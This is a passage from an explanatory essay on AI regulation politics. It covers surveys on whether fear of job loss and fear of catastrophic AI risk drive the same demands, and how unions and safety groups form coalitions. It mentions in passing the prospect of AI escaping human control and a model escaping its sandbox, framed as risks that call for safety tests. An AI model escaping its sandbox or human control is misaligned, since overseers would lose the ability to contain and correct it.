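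People who thought AI was riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. This is consistent with the idea that different fears lead to similar demands. But the experiment had no scenario about AI escaping human control, and "safety" at work could mean protection from injury, unfair bosses or job loss. The experiment therefore can't show whether someone who fears unemployment and someone who fears extinction would accept the same law.

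Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a different method to study how people's opinions are related. They interviewed 1,506 people in Germany by telephone in June 2023 and built a Bayesian network from the answers. This is a diagram with arrows between related answers, in which each answer's probability depends directly only on the answers whose arrows point to it. For example, an arrow from interest in AI to knowledge of the EU's AI law would mean that a person's interest helps predict whether she has heard of the law.

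Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political preferences and on whether they thought the EU's rules were adequate. The researchers found that political ideology played a larger part in how opinions fitted together among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity, whose opinions followed a more technocratic pattern.

The two groups in that comparison overlap, because people who answered that AI was both a risk and an opportunity were counted in both. The researchers also excluded arrows from opinions about AI to political preferences, so the network couldn't show whether any voters changed parties because of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such role for ideology, either in whether people thought AI required regulation or in which designs they preferred. They compared people by left-right ideology, whereas the German study used voting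 intentions, which may explain part of the difference.

The German survey recorded fear of job loss and fear of losing control as separate themes, so its data could show whether one fear is more strongly associated with support for legal limits. However, the data predate most of the laws now in dispute.

### Do the two concerns help each other?

Politicians who attack AI companies often combine economic and catastrophic risks. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Casar wants the new House majority to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives" from AI billionaires. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat who easily won re-election, campaigned on inequality and attacked technology executives who warn of extinction while building bunkers. A message like this can reach people with either fear, though nobody has shown that it wins more votes than a message about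 jobs alone.

The alliance works best when its members want to block something, because they don't have to agree on a replacement. For example, a union and a safety group can both oppose a freeze on state laws, even if the union wants to protect a rule about dismissals and the safety group one about audits.

They have more trouble agreeing on whom to elect. In a North Carolina Democratic primary, a Public First fund spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger. Safety advocates used money linked to Anthropic against a candidate from the wing of the party most critical of AI companies. Someone who mainly fears the power of AI billionaires has little reason to trust allies who depend on that money.

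A law that covers both kinds of risk doesn't have to be a bad one. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties and thresholds for each, and California addressed them in separate bills. The June draft in Congress disappointed both sides mostly because it offered audits of frontier developers in exchange for limits on the states. A federal law that set minimum safety standards and left workplace rules alone would remove much of that conflict, though companies would still face different state laws.

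Regulation fits the risks less well when politicians expect one restriction to solve both problems. A data center moratorium doesn't replace a laid-off accountant's income or show whether a new model can escape its sandbox. It might allow more time to address both problems, but Congress would still have to pass laws providing income transfers and requiring safety tests.
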